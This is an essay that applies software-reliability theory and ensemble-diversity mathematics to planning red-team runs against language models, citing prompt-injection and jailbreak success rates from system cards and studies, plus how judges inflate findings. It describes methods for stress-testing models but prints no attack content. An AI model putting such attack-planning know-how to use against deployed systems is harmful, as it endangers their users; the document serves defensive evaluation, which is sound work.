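Suppose a tester has decided what counts as a distinct failure, has run the best attacker once, and can do only one more run. The tester can run the same attacker again or try a weaker one that works differently. The better choice is the one more likely to find failures the first run missed, and the attackers' overall success rates aren't enough to determine which one that is.

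Software engineers faced the same choice long before language models existed, when they had to divide their effort between different ways of finding bugs. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) modelled this choice mathematically in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, and their model applies directly to red-team agents.

### Miss probabilities

Suppose a target has $N$ distinct failures. For each failure $j$, let $q_A(j)$ be attacker A's miss probability, the chance that one run of A doesn't find it, and define $q_B(j)$ the same way for attacker B. These probabilities vary across failures because an attacker can be good at finding some and almost never find others.

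Assume also that runs are independent. For any given failure, whether one run finds it has no effect on the chance that another run does. This is a reasonable assumption when attackers work separately and the tester merges their findings at the end. The chance that A and B both miss failure $j$ is then $q_A(j)\,q_B(j)$, and one run of each finds, on average,

$$N-\sum_j q_A(j)\,q_B(j)=N\big(1-E[q_Aq_B]\big)$$

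failures, where $E$ stands for the average over all $N$. Two runs of A find $N(1-E[q_A^2])$. The model takes the judge to be perfect, so it leaves out false reports.

After one run of A, another run helps only where the first one missed:

$$\text{gain from B}=\sum_j q_A(j)\big(1-q_B(j)\big),\qquad \text{gain from A again}=\sum_j q_A(j)\big(1-q_A(j)\big).$$

The gain from B is a measure of complementarity, or how often B finds what A tends to miss. Subtracting one gain from the other gives the exact condition. A with B beats A twice when

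$$E\big[q_A\,(q_B-q_A)\big]<0.$$

The difference $q_B-q_A$ is negative for failures that B is more likely to find than A. The factor $q_A$ gives the most weight to failures that A usually misses. B can therefore add more than another run of A even if it is much worse on the failures that A nearly always finds, provided it does better on those that A usually misses.

### An example with ten failures

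Suppose a target has six easy failures and four hard ones. Attacker A is very good at finding the easy ones and poor at finding the hard ones, while attacker B's performance differs less between the two.

| | Attacker A | Attacker B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding each easy failure | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Chance of finding each hard failure | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Expected failures found in one run | 5.8 | 4.8 |

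A is the stronger attacker in a single run, but a second run of A adds only 0.90 failures on average, because the first has already found most of the easy ones and the second is no better at finding the hard ones. Running B after A instead adds 1.44 failures on average, of which 1.08 are hard ones. Two runs of A therefore find an average of 6.70 failures, while one run of each attacker finds 7.24.

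B could be far weaker overall and still be the better second choice. If it never found an easy failure but kept its 0.3 chance of finding each hard one, it would find only 1.2 failures by itself. But running A and B once each would find 6.88, more than running A twice.

Adding B finds more failures than running A again only if B's chance of finding a hard failure is above 0.15. If that chance falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the same as A's, A and B together find an average of only 6.52 failures, fewer than two runs of A.

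A pool with one run of each attacker has to beat two runs of B as well as two runs of A, so it also needs $E[q_B(q_A-q_B)]<0$. Two runs of B find 7.08 failures, more than two runs of A, even though A is better in a single run. The strongest attacker can thus change with the budget. Here the pool finds 0.54 more failures than two runs of A but only 0.16 more than two runs of B.

### Why a second run finds less than one might expect

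A tester who knew only the average miss probabilities, 0.42 for A and 0.52 for B, might multiply them to estimate how much a pair would miss. The correct formula has an extra term:

$$E[q_Aq_B]=E[q_A]\,E[q_B]+\mathrm{Cov}(q_A,q_B).$$

The covariance is positive when A and B tend to miss the same failures and negative when each tends to find what the other misses. In the example it is 0.058, so the pair misses 27.6% of the failures rather than the 21.8% given by multiplying their miss rates.

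For two runs of the same attacker, the covariance becomes a variance:

$$E[q_A^2]=E[q_A]^2+\mathrm{Var}(q_A).$$

On average, repeated runs never find more failures than simple multiplication predicts, because a variance can't be negative, and they find fewer whenever some failures are harder to find than others. If A's miss probability were 0.42 for every failure, two runs would find 8.24 of the ten. They find 6.70 because a failure that A missed once is probably hard for A to find.

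Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 shows this effect in tests with a fixed set of prompt injections from a public competition. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the second figure would be about 38%. Presumably it is lower because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others.

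In a separate test in the same document, an adaptive attacker called Shade made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Claude Opus 4.8 with extended thinking, 7.03% of all attempts succeeded. With that success rate in every scenario, Shade would almost certainly have broken all 40, but it failed to break 17. Successes were even more concentrated against Claude Opus 5, where all of them came from just one of 14 tasks in which the model operated a computer through the screen. Some of this clustering may come from the attacker reusing whatever worked, rather than from differences in difficulty. Either way, another 200 attempts of the same kind would probably break few new scenarios.

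Combining the two identities gives the condition for preferring B in another form:

$$E[q_A]\big(E[q_B]-E[q_A]\big)<\mathrm{Var}(q_A)-\mathrm{Cov}(q_A,q_B).$$

The left side is the loss from B's weaker average performance, and the right side is the gain from B missing different failures. In the example, the loss is 0.042 and the gain is 0.096.

The sign of the covariance doesn't determine whether A with B beats two runs of the better attacker. In the example the covariance is positive, so A and B tend to miss the same failures, yet the pair still beats two runs of either. The pair can also do worse when the covariance is negative. Suppose A misses two failures with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2, and B misses them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8. The covariance is negative, but B is so much weaker that A with B misses 0.25 failures on average, compared with 0.05 for two runs of A.

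### How software reliability research reached these results

The formulas come from a slightly different problem. In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams each write their own version of the same program. If the versions failed independently, two that each failed once in a thousand runs would fail together only once in a million.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why even teams that never speak to each other tend to write programs that fail on the same difficult inputs. They considered a population of programmers and let $\theta(x)$ be the proportion whose programs would fail on input $x$. Two programs drawn at random both fail on that input with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over inputs, the probability of a joint failure is the square of the mean of $\theta$ plus its variance,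 so the programs fail independently only if $\theta$ is the same for practically every input.

Assuming that programs fail independently can lead to very large errors. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example with five possible inputs, in which a single program fails with probability 0.0058. Squaring that gives 0.0000336 as the probability that two programs fail together. The true figure is 0.0037, about 110 times higher, so adding the second program removes only about a third of the failures.

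In red teaming, each input corresponds to a failure that could be found, and each faulty program corresponds to a run that misses it. The variance that makes two programs fail on the same input also makes a second run of one attacker tend to miss the same failures as the first.

Littlewood and Miller (1989) introduced the covariance term in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. They supposed that the teams had to use different methods, such as different programming languages, so that each method had its own pattern of difficulty. Because a covariance can be negative, two such programs could in theory fail together less often than independent ones would. The 2001 review expresses doubt that anyone could justify assuming this in advance for a real system. The equivalent for attackers would be assuming, without measurement, that models from two developers have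 opposite blind spots.

Littlewood and colleagues then applied the same reasoning to methods of finding faults, which is the version closest to red teaming. They illustrated this with an earlier experiment on railway signalling software, in which students searched two simulated programs, each containing eight planted faults. The results cover 27 students who checked the code and 36 who tested how the program behaved. For each method, the team used the share of students who missed a fault to estimate the probability of missing it, then calculated how many faults each combination of methods would miss.

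| Method | Program 1: faults missed | Program 2: faults missed | Both programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking once | 41.2% | 44.0% | 42.6% |
| Testing once | 47.2% | 49.3% | 48.3% |
| Checking twice | 23.5% | 25.3% | 24.4% |
| Testing twice | 28.2% | 32.9% | 30.6% |
| Checking once and testing once | 19.9% | 17.9% | 18.9% |

Checking was the better method, but one round of each method beat two rounds of checking on both programs. The advantage was larger on Program 2, where the covariance was negative, than on Program 1, where it was slightly positive.

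The experiment used only sixteen planted faults and a few dozen students, so it is weak evidence for general claims about people and even weaker evidence for claims about AI attackers. It is still useful because it estimates the probability of missing each fault separately, which few red-team studies do.

### When the two attackers are equally good

Littlewood and colleagues also proved a result that favours variety without detailed knowledge of each failure. It rests on the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a standard result about averages of products:

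$$E[q_Aq_B]\le\sqrt{E[q_A^2]\;E[q_B^2]}.$$

If two runs of A miss as much as two runs of B, then $E[q_A^2]=E[q_B^2]$, and the right side equals that shared value. One run of each therefore never misses more than two runs of either, and it misses less unless, for every failure, A and B are equally likely to miss it.

An equivalent formula gives the size of the advantage:

$$E[q_Aq_B]=\tfrac12\big(E[q_A^2]+E[q_B^2]\big)-\tfrac12E\big[(q_A-q_B)^2\big].$$

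The pair misses less than the two repeated searches do on average, and the gap is half the mean squared difference between the attackers. Littlewood and colleagues use this squared difference to measure diversity. Unlike the text measures that RL-Hammer learned to exploit, it depends only on which failures each attacker finds, so rewording an attack doesn't change it.

The formula also implies that a mixed pair beats the *worse* of the two repeated searches, whatever the covariance, unless the attackers are identical. A tester who doesn't know which attacker is better can therefore run each once as insurance against repeating the worse one. The mixed pair isn't guaranteed to beat the better repeated search, which is the relevant comparison when the tester already knows which attacker is strongest.

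"Equally good" here means that two runs of either attacker find the same number of failures on average. Matching attackers by their single-run success rate doesn't secure the guarantee. Suppose there are two failures, which A misses with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, and B misses with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. Each attacker finds one failure on average in a single run. But two runs of A find 1.48 on average, while one run each of A and B finds only 1.42, because B is worse than A on the failure that A is more likely to miss.

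Littlewood and colleagues extend the result to larger pools. If several methods are interchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels never changes the outcome, the best plan is to use all of them as evenly as possible. With five runs and three methods, a 2-2-1 split beats a 3-1-1 split. Real attackers will seldom be interchangeable. The researchers suggest adjusting the effort behind each method until they match, for example by giving more time to the weaker method. A red-teamer could similarly give a weaker attacker more queries per run, although this uses up budget.

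The theorem applies to searches in which one success is enough. Littlewood and Miller found no comparably simple rule for systems in which two of three programs must agree, which is one reason to distinguish pools from ensembles that average or vote.

### Limiting cases

If A is at least as likely as B to find each failure, then $q_B-q_A$ is never negative, and B can't be the better second run at equal cost, however different its attacks look. The three weaker Gemini models that never broke Gemini 4 Argon are the extreme case, since a pool gains nothing from an attacker that always misses.

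In the opposite case, A can never find a particular failure, so running A again doesn't help, and a run of B adds B's full chance of finding it. Suppose A has no chance of finding the four hard failures in the example. Two runs of A then find 5.94 failures on average, while one run each of A and B finds 6.96, an advantage almost twice as large as before.

#### Larger budgets

After $n-1$ runs of A, the last run should go to B if $E[q_A^{\,n-1}(q_B-q_A)]<0$. Each additional run of A raises the power of $q_A$, which puts more weight on the failures that A finds hardest. In the example, B needed more than a 0.15 chance of finding the hard failures to be worth using as the second run, but needs only about 0.106 as the third. Once A has found most of the easy failures, a weak attacker that is slightly better than A on the hard ones becomes worth adding.

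But that compares B with yet another run of A. A pool must also beat a series of runs by B alone:

| Number of runs | All A | All B | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.70 | 7.08 | 7.24 (one A, one B) |
| 3 | 7.08 | 8.24 | 8.14 (one A, two B) |
| 4 | 7.38 | 8.89 | 8.73 (one A, three B) |

The pool finds more failures than B alone with two runs, but fewer with three or more. B eventually finds the easy failures too, so A's only advantage shrinks while B stays ahead on the hard ones. With a very large budget, the outcome depends on the failures that take the most runs to find. A mixture is then best if each attacker is better than the other at finding the failure the other finds hardest.

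The railway data meet this requirement. The fault that checkers missed most often got past 81% of checkers but only 28% of testers. The fault that testers missed most often got past 94% of testers but only 15% of checkers. With the same miss probabilities, four rounds of checking would miss 11.4% of the faults, while two rounds of each method would miss 4.7%. The mixture's advantage is proportionally larger than with two rounds.

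Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain why repeated runs can become so unproductive. Their data include repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests. For each request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. But average performance across all requests improves much more slowly, following a power law, because a few requests have a tiny chance of success on each attempt. They prove that the power law appears when there are enough of these very hard requests. Llama 3 8B was an exception because the attacks eventually broke it on every request, so it had no such group of hard requests to slow the average.

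Suppose A's chance of finding a failure in one run varies from failure to failure, spread evenly between 0 and 1. On average, $n$ runs then miss $1/(n+1)$ of the failures, so ten runs miss about 9%. If B's chances have the same spread but are unrelated to A's, five runs of each miss only $1/36$, or about 3%. Assuming they are unrelated is optimistic for two language models, which may well have trouble finding the same failures. If B's hardest failures are the same as A's, the pool slows down just as A does.

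#### Unequal costs

When runs differ in price, plans should be compared at equal cost. If the weaker version of B, which has a 0.6 chance of finding each easy failure and a 0.1 chance of finding each hard one, costs half as much as A, the tester could buy one run of A and two of B for the price of two runs of A. That plan finds 6.99 failures on average, compared with 6.70 for two runs of A, even though a single run of B is no more likely than a run of A to find either kind of failure.

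This is not evidence for variety, however, because four runs of B cost the same and find 7.22. A cheap attacker can raise the total because the tester can afford more runs of it, so a fair test of a mixed pool should include the cheap attacker by itself. The HoF-Bench comparison, in which twelve runs of three inexpensive models found more flaws at about half the price, needs this check before anyone credits the result to mixing.

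A more expensive attacker can also be worth adding. If the original B costs twice as much as A, running A and B once each costs as much as running A three times but finds slightly more failures (7.24 compared with 7.08).

Deciding what counts as one run can be difficult. *SIR* (2026) introduces an attacker for AI agents that operate computers and compares it with another attacker, MUZZLE. Each could run the target ten times per task, but MUZZLE also queries a language model repeatedly before each run, so their total effort was not equal.

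*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) warns against comparing success rates that count attempts differently. It likens this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts, so almost any attacker can look better than its rival if it gets more tries.

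### Grouping and weighting the failures

Red teams will rarely have enough runs to estimate a miss probability for every failure. Littlewood and colleagues suggest estimating one for each class of fault instead. In the railway experiment, checkers missed 70% of faults in code for the trains' routes and 33% of other faults, while testers missed 29% of the route faults and 55% of the others.

These averages hide the differences within each class, which makes repeated runs look better than they are. Littlewood and colleagues point out this bias, but it also affects one of their own examples. For a new program whose faults divide equally between the two classes, they calculate that testing twice would miss 19.2% of the faults and a mixture 19.4%. They use this to show that repetition can do better despite a negative covariance. That is correct in general, but in this example repetition only appears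 better because of the averaging. Giving the sixteen individual faults the corresponding weights changes the figures to 23.4% for testing twice and 19.5% for the mixture.

A red-team report that gives only success rates by category could mislead a tester in the same way. It can understate how much two runs of one attacker overlap and make a pool seem less useful than it is.

Littlewood and colleagues also prove parallel results for a version of the model in which each fault counts in proportion to how often it would make the program fail in use. This weighting can change which method is best, because faults vary greatly in importance. The 2001 review cites a study of IBM systems in which about a third of the discovered faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. An attacker that is very good at finding failures of that kind could add many items to a pool's list while barely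 improving the target's safety.

### When runs share what they find

Independence ends when one attacker can see another's results. Let $r_B(j)$ be the chance that B misses failure $j$ after A has missed it and passed on its notes, and let $r_A(j)$ be the same for a second run of A with the same notes. The condition for choosing B becomes

$$E\big[q_A\,(r_B-r_A)\big]<0.$$

The tester now has to know how each attacker performs *with* the notes, which its separate runs don't reveal.

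Notes from a first run can reduce the need for a different attacker. Suppose A's second run gets a list of the failures its first run found and an instruction to look elsewhere. If this raises its chance of finding each hard failure from 0.1 to 0.25 and doesn't change its chance of finding easy ones, the two runs of A find 7.24 failures on average, as many as one run of A and one of an independent B. A fair comparison would therefore give B the same list, which might also improve its chances.

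Sharing can also make attackers more alike. If B sees A's successful attacks and begins to imitate them, it may lose the advantage on hard failures that made it worth adding. If it copies A completely, the pair finds 6.70 failures, the same as two runs of A. The DeepMind swarm shows how this could happen, since agents with a shared leaderboard settled sooner on the same promising strategies. Popov and Littlewood, in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, study a similar trade-off, in which testing can make each version of a program more reliable but reduce the diversity between versions.

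In a relay, B starts from A's near misses, so it could be much more likely to find the failures A just missed than it would be in a separate run. Two attackers that add little in separate runs might do well together, and the independent model would underestimate their combined results.

An adaptive attacker learns from its earlier attempts within a run, so one run of 300 queries can break more scenarios than two separate runs of 150. The strongest DeepMind attacker broke 13 scenarios with 150 queries and 34 with 320. Two separate 150-query runs would have broken at most 26 on average, even if they had no scenarios in common. At least in that experiment, the attacker gained more from continuing its search than it could have gained from starting again. A pool that divides the budget among several attackers gives up some of this gain, so it should be compared with one long run of the best attacker.

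## What ensemble diversity decompositions do and do not show

Machine-learning researchers have studied varied groups of predictors, called ensembles, for decades. All the members answer the same question, and a fixed rule, usually averaging or voting, combines their answers into one. Several theorems give the exact amount an ensemble gains from disagreement among its members. However, these theorems compare the ensemble with its average member, and they assume a way of combining answers that a pool of attackers doesn't use.

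### Averaging beats the average member

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, gave a short proof for networks that estimate a number. Let $y$ be the true value and $f_i$ the prediction of member $i$. The ensemble's output is the weighted average $\bar f=\sum_i w_if_i$, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. Each member's error splits into its distance from the average and the error of the average itself:

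$$f_i-y=(f_i-\bar f)+(\bar f-y).$$

Squaring both sides and taking the weighted average over members gives

$$\sum_i w_i(f_i-y)^2=\sum_i w_i(f_i-\bar f)^2+(\bar f-y)^2+2(\bar f-y)\sum_i w_i(f_i-\bar f).$$

The last sum is zero, because distances above and below the average cancel. Rearranging the rest gives the *ambiguity decomposition*:

$$\underbrace{(\bar f-y)^2}_{\text{error of the average}}=\underbrace{\sum_i w_i(f_i-y)^2}_{\text{members' average error}}-\underbrace{\sum_i w_i(f_i-\bar f)^2}_{\text{ambiguity}}.$$

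The ambiguity is the spread of the members' predictions around their average. It can't be negative, so the squared error of the average prediction is never larger than the members' average squared error. The table shows the calculation for three pairs of equally weighted predictions when the true value is 10.

| Predictions | Average | Members' squared errors | Average of those errors | Ambiguity | Squared error of the average |
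|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 14 | 11 | 4 and 16 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 10.5 and 14 | 12.25 | 0.25 and 16 | 8.125 | 3.0625 | 5.0625 |
| 8 and 20 | 14 | 4 and 100 | 52 | 36 | 16 |

Averaging 8 and 14 gives a better answer than either member. Averaging 10.5 and 14, as in the second row, gives an error about twenty times that of the better member, although the identity still holds exactly. Both predictions in that row are too high, so their average is further from the truth than the better one. With two equally weighted members, the average beats the better member only if the two err in opposite directions and the larger error is less than three times the smaller.

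Unequal weights can help. Weighting 8 by two-thirds and 14 by one-third gives exactly 10, but when 14 is paired with 10.5, its best weight is zero. Krogh and Vedelsby note that a member's best weight may be zero because it is inaccurate or because it largely repeats the others.

They also write "We want the networks to disagree!", but only if the members' own errors do not rise. Their experiment shows why this condition matters. They trained five networks to imitate a square wave and made them differ by withholding some of the 200 training examples from each. Withholding 40 examples from each network gave the same ensemble error as withholding none. By the identity, any gain in disagreement must have been offset by an equal rise in the members' average error.

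### Page's diversity prediction theorem

Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, presents the equal-weight version as the *diversity prediction theorem*: crowd error equals average error minus diversity. This is separate from the "diversity trumps ability" theorem that Page proved with Lu Hong. Page uses an example from the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, in which a crowd guessed the weight of a steer. The crowd's squared error was 0.6, while the average squared error of its members was over 2,000.

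The algebra guarantees that the crowd beats its average member, but not that it comes so close to the truth. It came that close because the guesses that were too high almost perfectly balanced those that were too low, and the theorem does not imply that they will.

Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, shows that the identity is a form of Pythagoras's theorem and objects to treating its two terms as if they could be adjusted independently. Changing a prediction usually changes both the average error and the diversity. In the table above, replacing 14 with 20 quadruples the diversity and raises the crowd's error from 1 to 16. Diversity also can't exceed the average error, because the crowd's error can't be negative, so a very diverse group must contain some very inaccurate members.

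Romaniega quotes a lecture in which Page says that a crowd's error can be large only if its diversity is small. The predictions 8 and 20 are a counterexample, because they differ widely and their average is still off by 4. But Romaniega also notes that Page gets this right in the book *The Diversity Bonus*, which warns against simply choosing the most diverse group.

Eliezer Yudkowsky raises a more basic objection in *the error of crowds*. The identity would hold even if someone treated the brightness of fireflies as estimates of a share price, so it can't be evidence about how groups reason. It also depends on squaring the errors. Suppose the true value is 10 and the penalty is the square root of the distance from it. The predictions 10.5 and 14 then have penalties of 0.71 and 2, or 1.35 on average, while their average has a penalty of 1.5. By this measure, averaging is worse than picking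 one of the two predictions at random. Averaging is certain to do worse only when everyone errs in the same direction, but the example shows that its benefit depends on how the user scores mistakes.

### Bias, variance and covariance

The identity applies to one set of predictions. Training involves chance, though, because a model trained on another sample of data, or from another random starting point, would predict something else. Averaging over these possibilities for an ensemble of $m$ members with equal weights gives the *bias-variance-covariance decomposition* of Ueda and Nakano (1996):

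$$E\big[(\bar f-y)^2\big]=\big(E[\bar f]-y\big)^2+\frac1m\,\overline{\text{var}}+\Big(1-\frac1m\Big)\overline{\text{cov}}.$$

The first term is the ensemble's squared bias, which is the squared error of its average output across training runs. The second contains the members' average variance, which measures how much each member's output changes between training runs. The third contains the average covariance between pairs of members, which is positive when their outputs tend to deviate from their averages in the same direction.

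Suppose ten members have no bias and a variance of 4 each. If their errors are independent, the ensemble's expected error is 0.4. If the average covariance between members is 2, the expected error rises to 2.2, and even an infinite number of such members would leave an error of 2. Adding members reduces the variance term but doesn't reduce a bias that all of them share.

The covariance condition derived earlier for two attackers has a similar form to this formula, but it concerns their probabilities of missing each failure rather than numerical errors that can cancel.

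### Diversity as part of a trade-off

Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, extend this kind of accounting to other ways of scoring a prediction. For many loss functions, they prove that

$$\text{expected loss}=\text{noise}+\text{average bias}+\text{average variance}-\text{diversity}.$$

Noise is the unavoidable error from randomness in the true answers. Bias is the loss of a member's typical prediction, and variance measures how its predictions scatter around that typical one. Diversity is the members' expected disagreement with the combined output, and measuring it doesn't require the true answers.

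The equation is exact only if the ensemble combines its members in a particular way. The right output is the one with the smallest average loss when compared with the members' predictions, and it changes with the loss function:

| Loss function | Type of prediction | Required combining rule | Does the exact equation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Number | Arithmetic mean | Yes |
| Cross-entropy | Probability of each class | Geometric mean, rescaled to add up to 1 | Yes |
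| Poisson loss | Count | Geometric mean | Yes |
| Itakura-Saito loss | Positive number | Harmonic mean | Yes |
| Absolute error | Number | Median | No |
| 0/1 loss (right or wrong) | Class label | Majority vote | No |

For example, if two members give a class probabilities of 0.7 and 0.97, the rule for cross-entropy combines them into about 0.90, while ordinary averaging gives 0.835. Ordinary averaging still never does worse than the average member under cross-entropy, but the size of the gain then depends on the correct answer.

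Wood and colleagues argue against maximising diversity, even though it has a minus sign in the equation, because a change that makes members more diverse usually changes their bias and variance too. They compared ensembles of small neural networks with ensembles of larger ones on images of handwritten digits. The small networks were considerably more diverse, but the ensembles of larger networks gave better results because each network was more accurate.

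Another of their experiments tested random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees that add extra randomness to how each tree splits the data. On the digits, voting by a random forest was initially worse than voting by ordinary trees trained on random resamples, but it overtook them as the number of trees grew. The extra randomness made the individual trees less reliable, and the added diversity more than made up for it.

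A diversity score can appear to predict success very well in one experiment and only moderately well in the next. When an experiment only added more networks of the same kind, diversity accounted for over 99% of the variation in how much the ensemble improved on its average member. When another kept ten trees and varied their depth, which also changed each tree's accuracy, the figure fell to about 59%. *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) had earlier studied ten diversity measures and found none more successful than the others.

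According to the theory, combining networks that differ only in the randomness of their training reduces variance but not bias, because they all have the same typical prediction. Combining different kinds of models can also reduce bias below the members' average. A failure that an attacker never finds is rather like a bias, since running the same attacker again doesn't help but using a different one might.

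### Good and bad diversity in a vote

When classifiers vote, measuring how much their diversity helps requires knowing the correct answers. Suppose three classifiers vote A, A and B. If the correct answer is A, the majority is right while a third of the members are wrong, so voting beats the average member. If the correct answer is B, the majority is wrong while only two-thirds of the members are, so voting does worse. The members disagree by the same amount in both cases. Wood and colleagues prove that, under 0/1 loss, no rule for combining the members avoids this dependence on the correct answer.

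Brown and Kuncheva (2010), in *"Good" and "Bad" Diversity in Majority Vote Ensembles*, separate the two cases for questions with two possible answers:

$$\text{majority error}=\text{average member error}-\text{good diversity}+\text{bad diversity}.$$

Good diversity is the average share of members that disagree with the majority, counted only where the majority is right. Bad diversity is the same share counted where the majority is wrong, so the dissenting members are correct but outvoted.

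In their example, three voters are each right 60% of the time. In the best arrangement, exactly two are right on 90% of questions and none on the other 10%. Good diversity is 0.3 and bad diversity is 0, so the majority's error is $0.4-0.3=0.1$. In the worst arrangement, all three are right on 40% of questions and exactly one is right on the other 60%. Bad diversity is 0.2, and the majority is wrong 60% of the time, more often than any single voter.

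Brown and Kuncheva also simulated ensembles of up to 1,001 very simple classifiers. They built some from classifiers only slightly better than chance and others from the most accurate quarter of a larger collection. The weaker classifiers gained more from voting, but their ensembles never became as accurate as those built from the better ones.

### Attackers neither average nor vote

A pool finds a failure if any of its attackers finds it. The members of an ensemble must produce one answer together, whereas attackers can report different failures and all be right. The kind of variety that helps a pool is therefore different from the kind that helps an ensemble. The table applies both rules to three members that are each right 60% of the time. For an attacker, being right means finding a given failure.

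| How successes fall | Majority is wrong | No member is right |
|---|---|---|
| Two members right (90%) or none (10%) | 10% | 10% |
| Each member right independently | 35.2% | 6.4% |
| All members right (40%) or exactly one (60%) | 60% | 0% |

When only one member of a voting ensemble is correct, the disagreement counts as bad diversity, but a failure that only one attacker finds is the main reason for having a pool of attackers. A tester who chose attackers with a measure designed for voting ensembles could therefore reject the ones that add most.

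The gap between the two rules can also be large in practice. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example in which a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answers each maths problem in a set many times. At least one answer is correct for 98% of the problems, but the most common answer is correct for only about 43%.

Averaging a good member's answer with a poor one's can make it worse, as averaging 10.5 with 14 did. A weak attacker can't undo a strong attacker's finding, because the failure is real whatever the weak attacker reports. If every member keeps its own budget, a pool finds at least as many failures as its best member, which is a stronger guarantee than averaging offers.

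But the guarantee is of little use when the budget is fixed, because any queries given to a weak attacker are taken from the others. In the DeepMind experiment, giving about half the queries to one of the weaker Gemini models would have cut the strongest attacker's successes by more than half, and the weaker model would have added none. Ensemble decompositions don't account for this loss, because they describe the error of a given set of predictors and not what the same budget could have achieved if spent differently.

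The earlier formula for a mixed pair of attackers has the same limitation as the ambiguity decomposition, because it compares the pair with the average of the two repeated searches rather than with the better one.

### How false reports accumulate

The "any member" rule applies to mistakes too. Suppose attacker A reports a failure and attacker B doesn't. The pool lists the failure either way, so their disagreement is valuable if the failure is real but adds a false report if A is wrong. An average or a vote would have given B some influence over the result.

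Suppose a target has ten failures and each run has a 30% chance of finding each one. Each run also sends 40 harmless results to a judge, which wrongly accepts 5% of them. For simplicity, assume that runs are independent, the judge accepts every real failure, and no two false reports are alike.

| Runs | Real failures on the list | False reports on the list | Share of the list that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
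| 1 | 3.0 | 2 | 60% |
| 2 | 5.1 | 4 | 56% |
| 4 | 7.6 | 8 | 49% |
| 8 | 9.4 | 16 | 37% |
| 16 | 10.0 | 32 | 24% |

Later runs find fewer new real failures because few remain and the tester merges repeats, but false reports keep coming at the same rate. The last eight runs add about half a real failure and sixteen false reports. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical study of discovery by AI systems, similarly finds that new genuine discoveries depend on how many valid ones remain, while false ones depend on the number of invalid candidates. It concludes that a searcher should devote more resources to checking as new valid discoveries become rarer.

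This also happens when one attacker runs repeatedly, so it isn't in itself an argument against a pool. A pool is at a disadvantage if its extra members are weaker, because more of what they send to the judge is harmless. It may also be at a disadvantage if a single attacker tends to repeat the same false reports, which the tester can merge, while different attackers produce different ones.

A formula from Chouldechova and colleagues shows how much the judge can flatter a weak attacker. If an attacker truly succeeds on a share $\alpha$ of its attempts, and the judge accepts a share $t$ of real successes and a share $f$ of harmless results, the expected measured success rate is

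$$t\,\alpha+f\,(1-\alpha).$$

With $t=0.9$ and $f=0.05$, an attacker that truly succeeds 20% of the time has a measured success rate of 22%, and 82% of its reported successes are real. An attacker that truly succeeds 2% of the time has a measured rate of 6.7%, and only 27% of its reported successes are real. One that never succeeds still has a measured rate of 5%. If the tester counts a scenario as broken when the judge marks at least one of 50 attempts as a success, and the judge's errors are independent, this last attacker will appear to break about 92% of scenarios.

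False reports can also make an attacker look complementary. An attacker that confuses the judge in an unusual way will produce "failures" that no other attacker found. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that attacks made of meaningless text may be an example. These can lead the target to produce confused replies that some judges mistake for compliance. Using the same judge for every attacker therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, and a tester should measure the judge's error rate for each attacker separately.

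Failures that are hard to find deserve particular suspicion. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) studies automatic checkers of maths answers and gives the chance that an accepted answer is false as

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)f}{\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the share of all attempts that the checker accepts. Suppose the checker never rejects a correct answer and wrongly accepts 5% of incorrect ones. If it accepts half of all attempts, about 5% of the accepted answers are false. If it accepts one in ten, about 47% are. The study had human experts recheck accepted answers, and the proportion of false ones was higher for problems that had needed more attempts. A varied pool is most useful for rare failures like these, so the finds that would justify its cost are also the ones that most need checking.

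### Where voting is useful

A tester might try to remove false reports by requiring two attackers to find each failure independently, which would turn the pool into a vote. In the earlier example with ten failures, attacker A finds 5.8 on average and A and B together find 7.24, but they find only 3.36 in common. Requiring agreement would therefore leave the tester with fewer real failures than A finds alone.

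Judges are a better place for a vote, because they do answer the same question about the same evidence: whether this attack really made the target fail. A judge's mistaken "yes" can be outweighed by the others. If three judges err independently, and each accepts 90% of real failures and 5% of harmless results, the rule for combining them has these effects:

| Rule for accepting a report | Real failures accepted | Harmless results accepted |
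|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 90.0% | 5.0% |
| Any of three judges says yes | 99.9% | 14.3% |
| At least two of three say yes | 97.2% | 0.7% |
| All three say yes | 72.9% | 0.01% |

The majority rule, which AutoRISE uses, improves both columns. In the example with sixteen runs, it would cut the false reports from 32 to about five, while the "any member" rule that suits attackers would nearly triple the original 32.

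Voting helps less when judges share blind spots, and extra votes can do harm. Iyengar shows that, when there are many candidates, a majority vote lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct if it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Language-model judges met this condition on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, but not on GPQA, a set of science questions. The distinction between good and bad diversity thus applies to judges too. A dissenting judge helps if the majority is right, but if the majority is wrong, the dissenter's correct vote is wasted.

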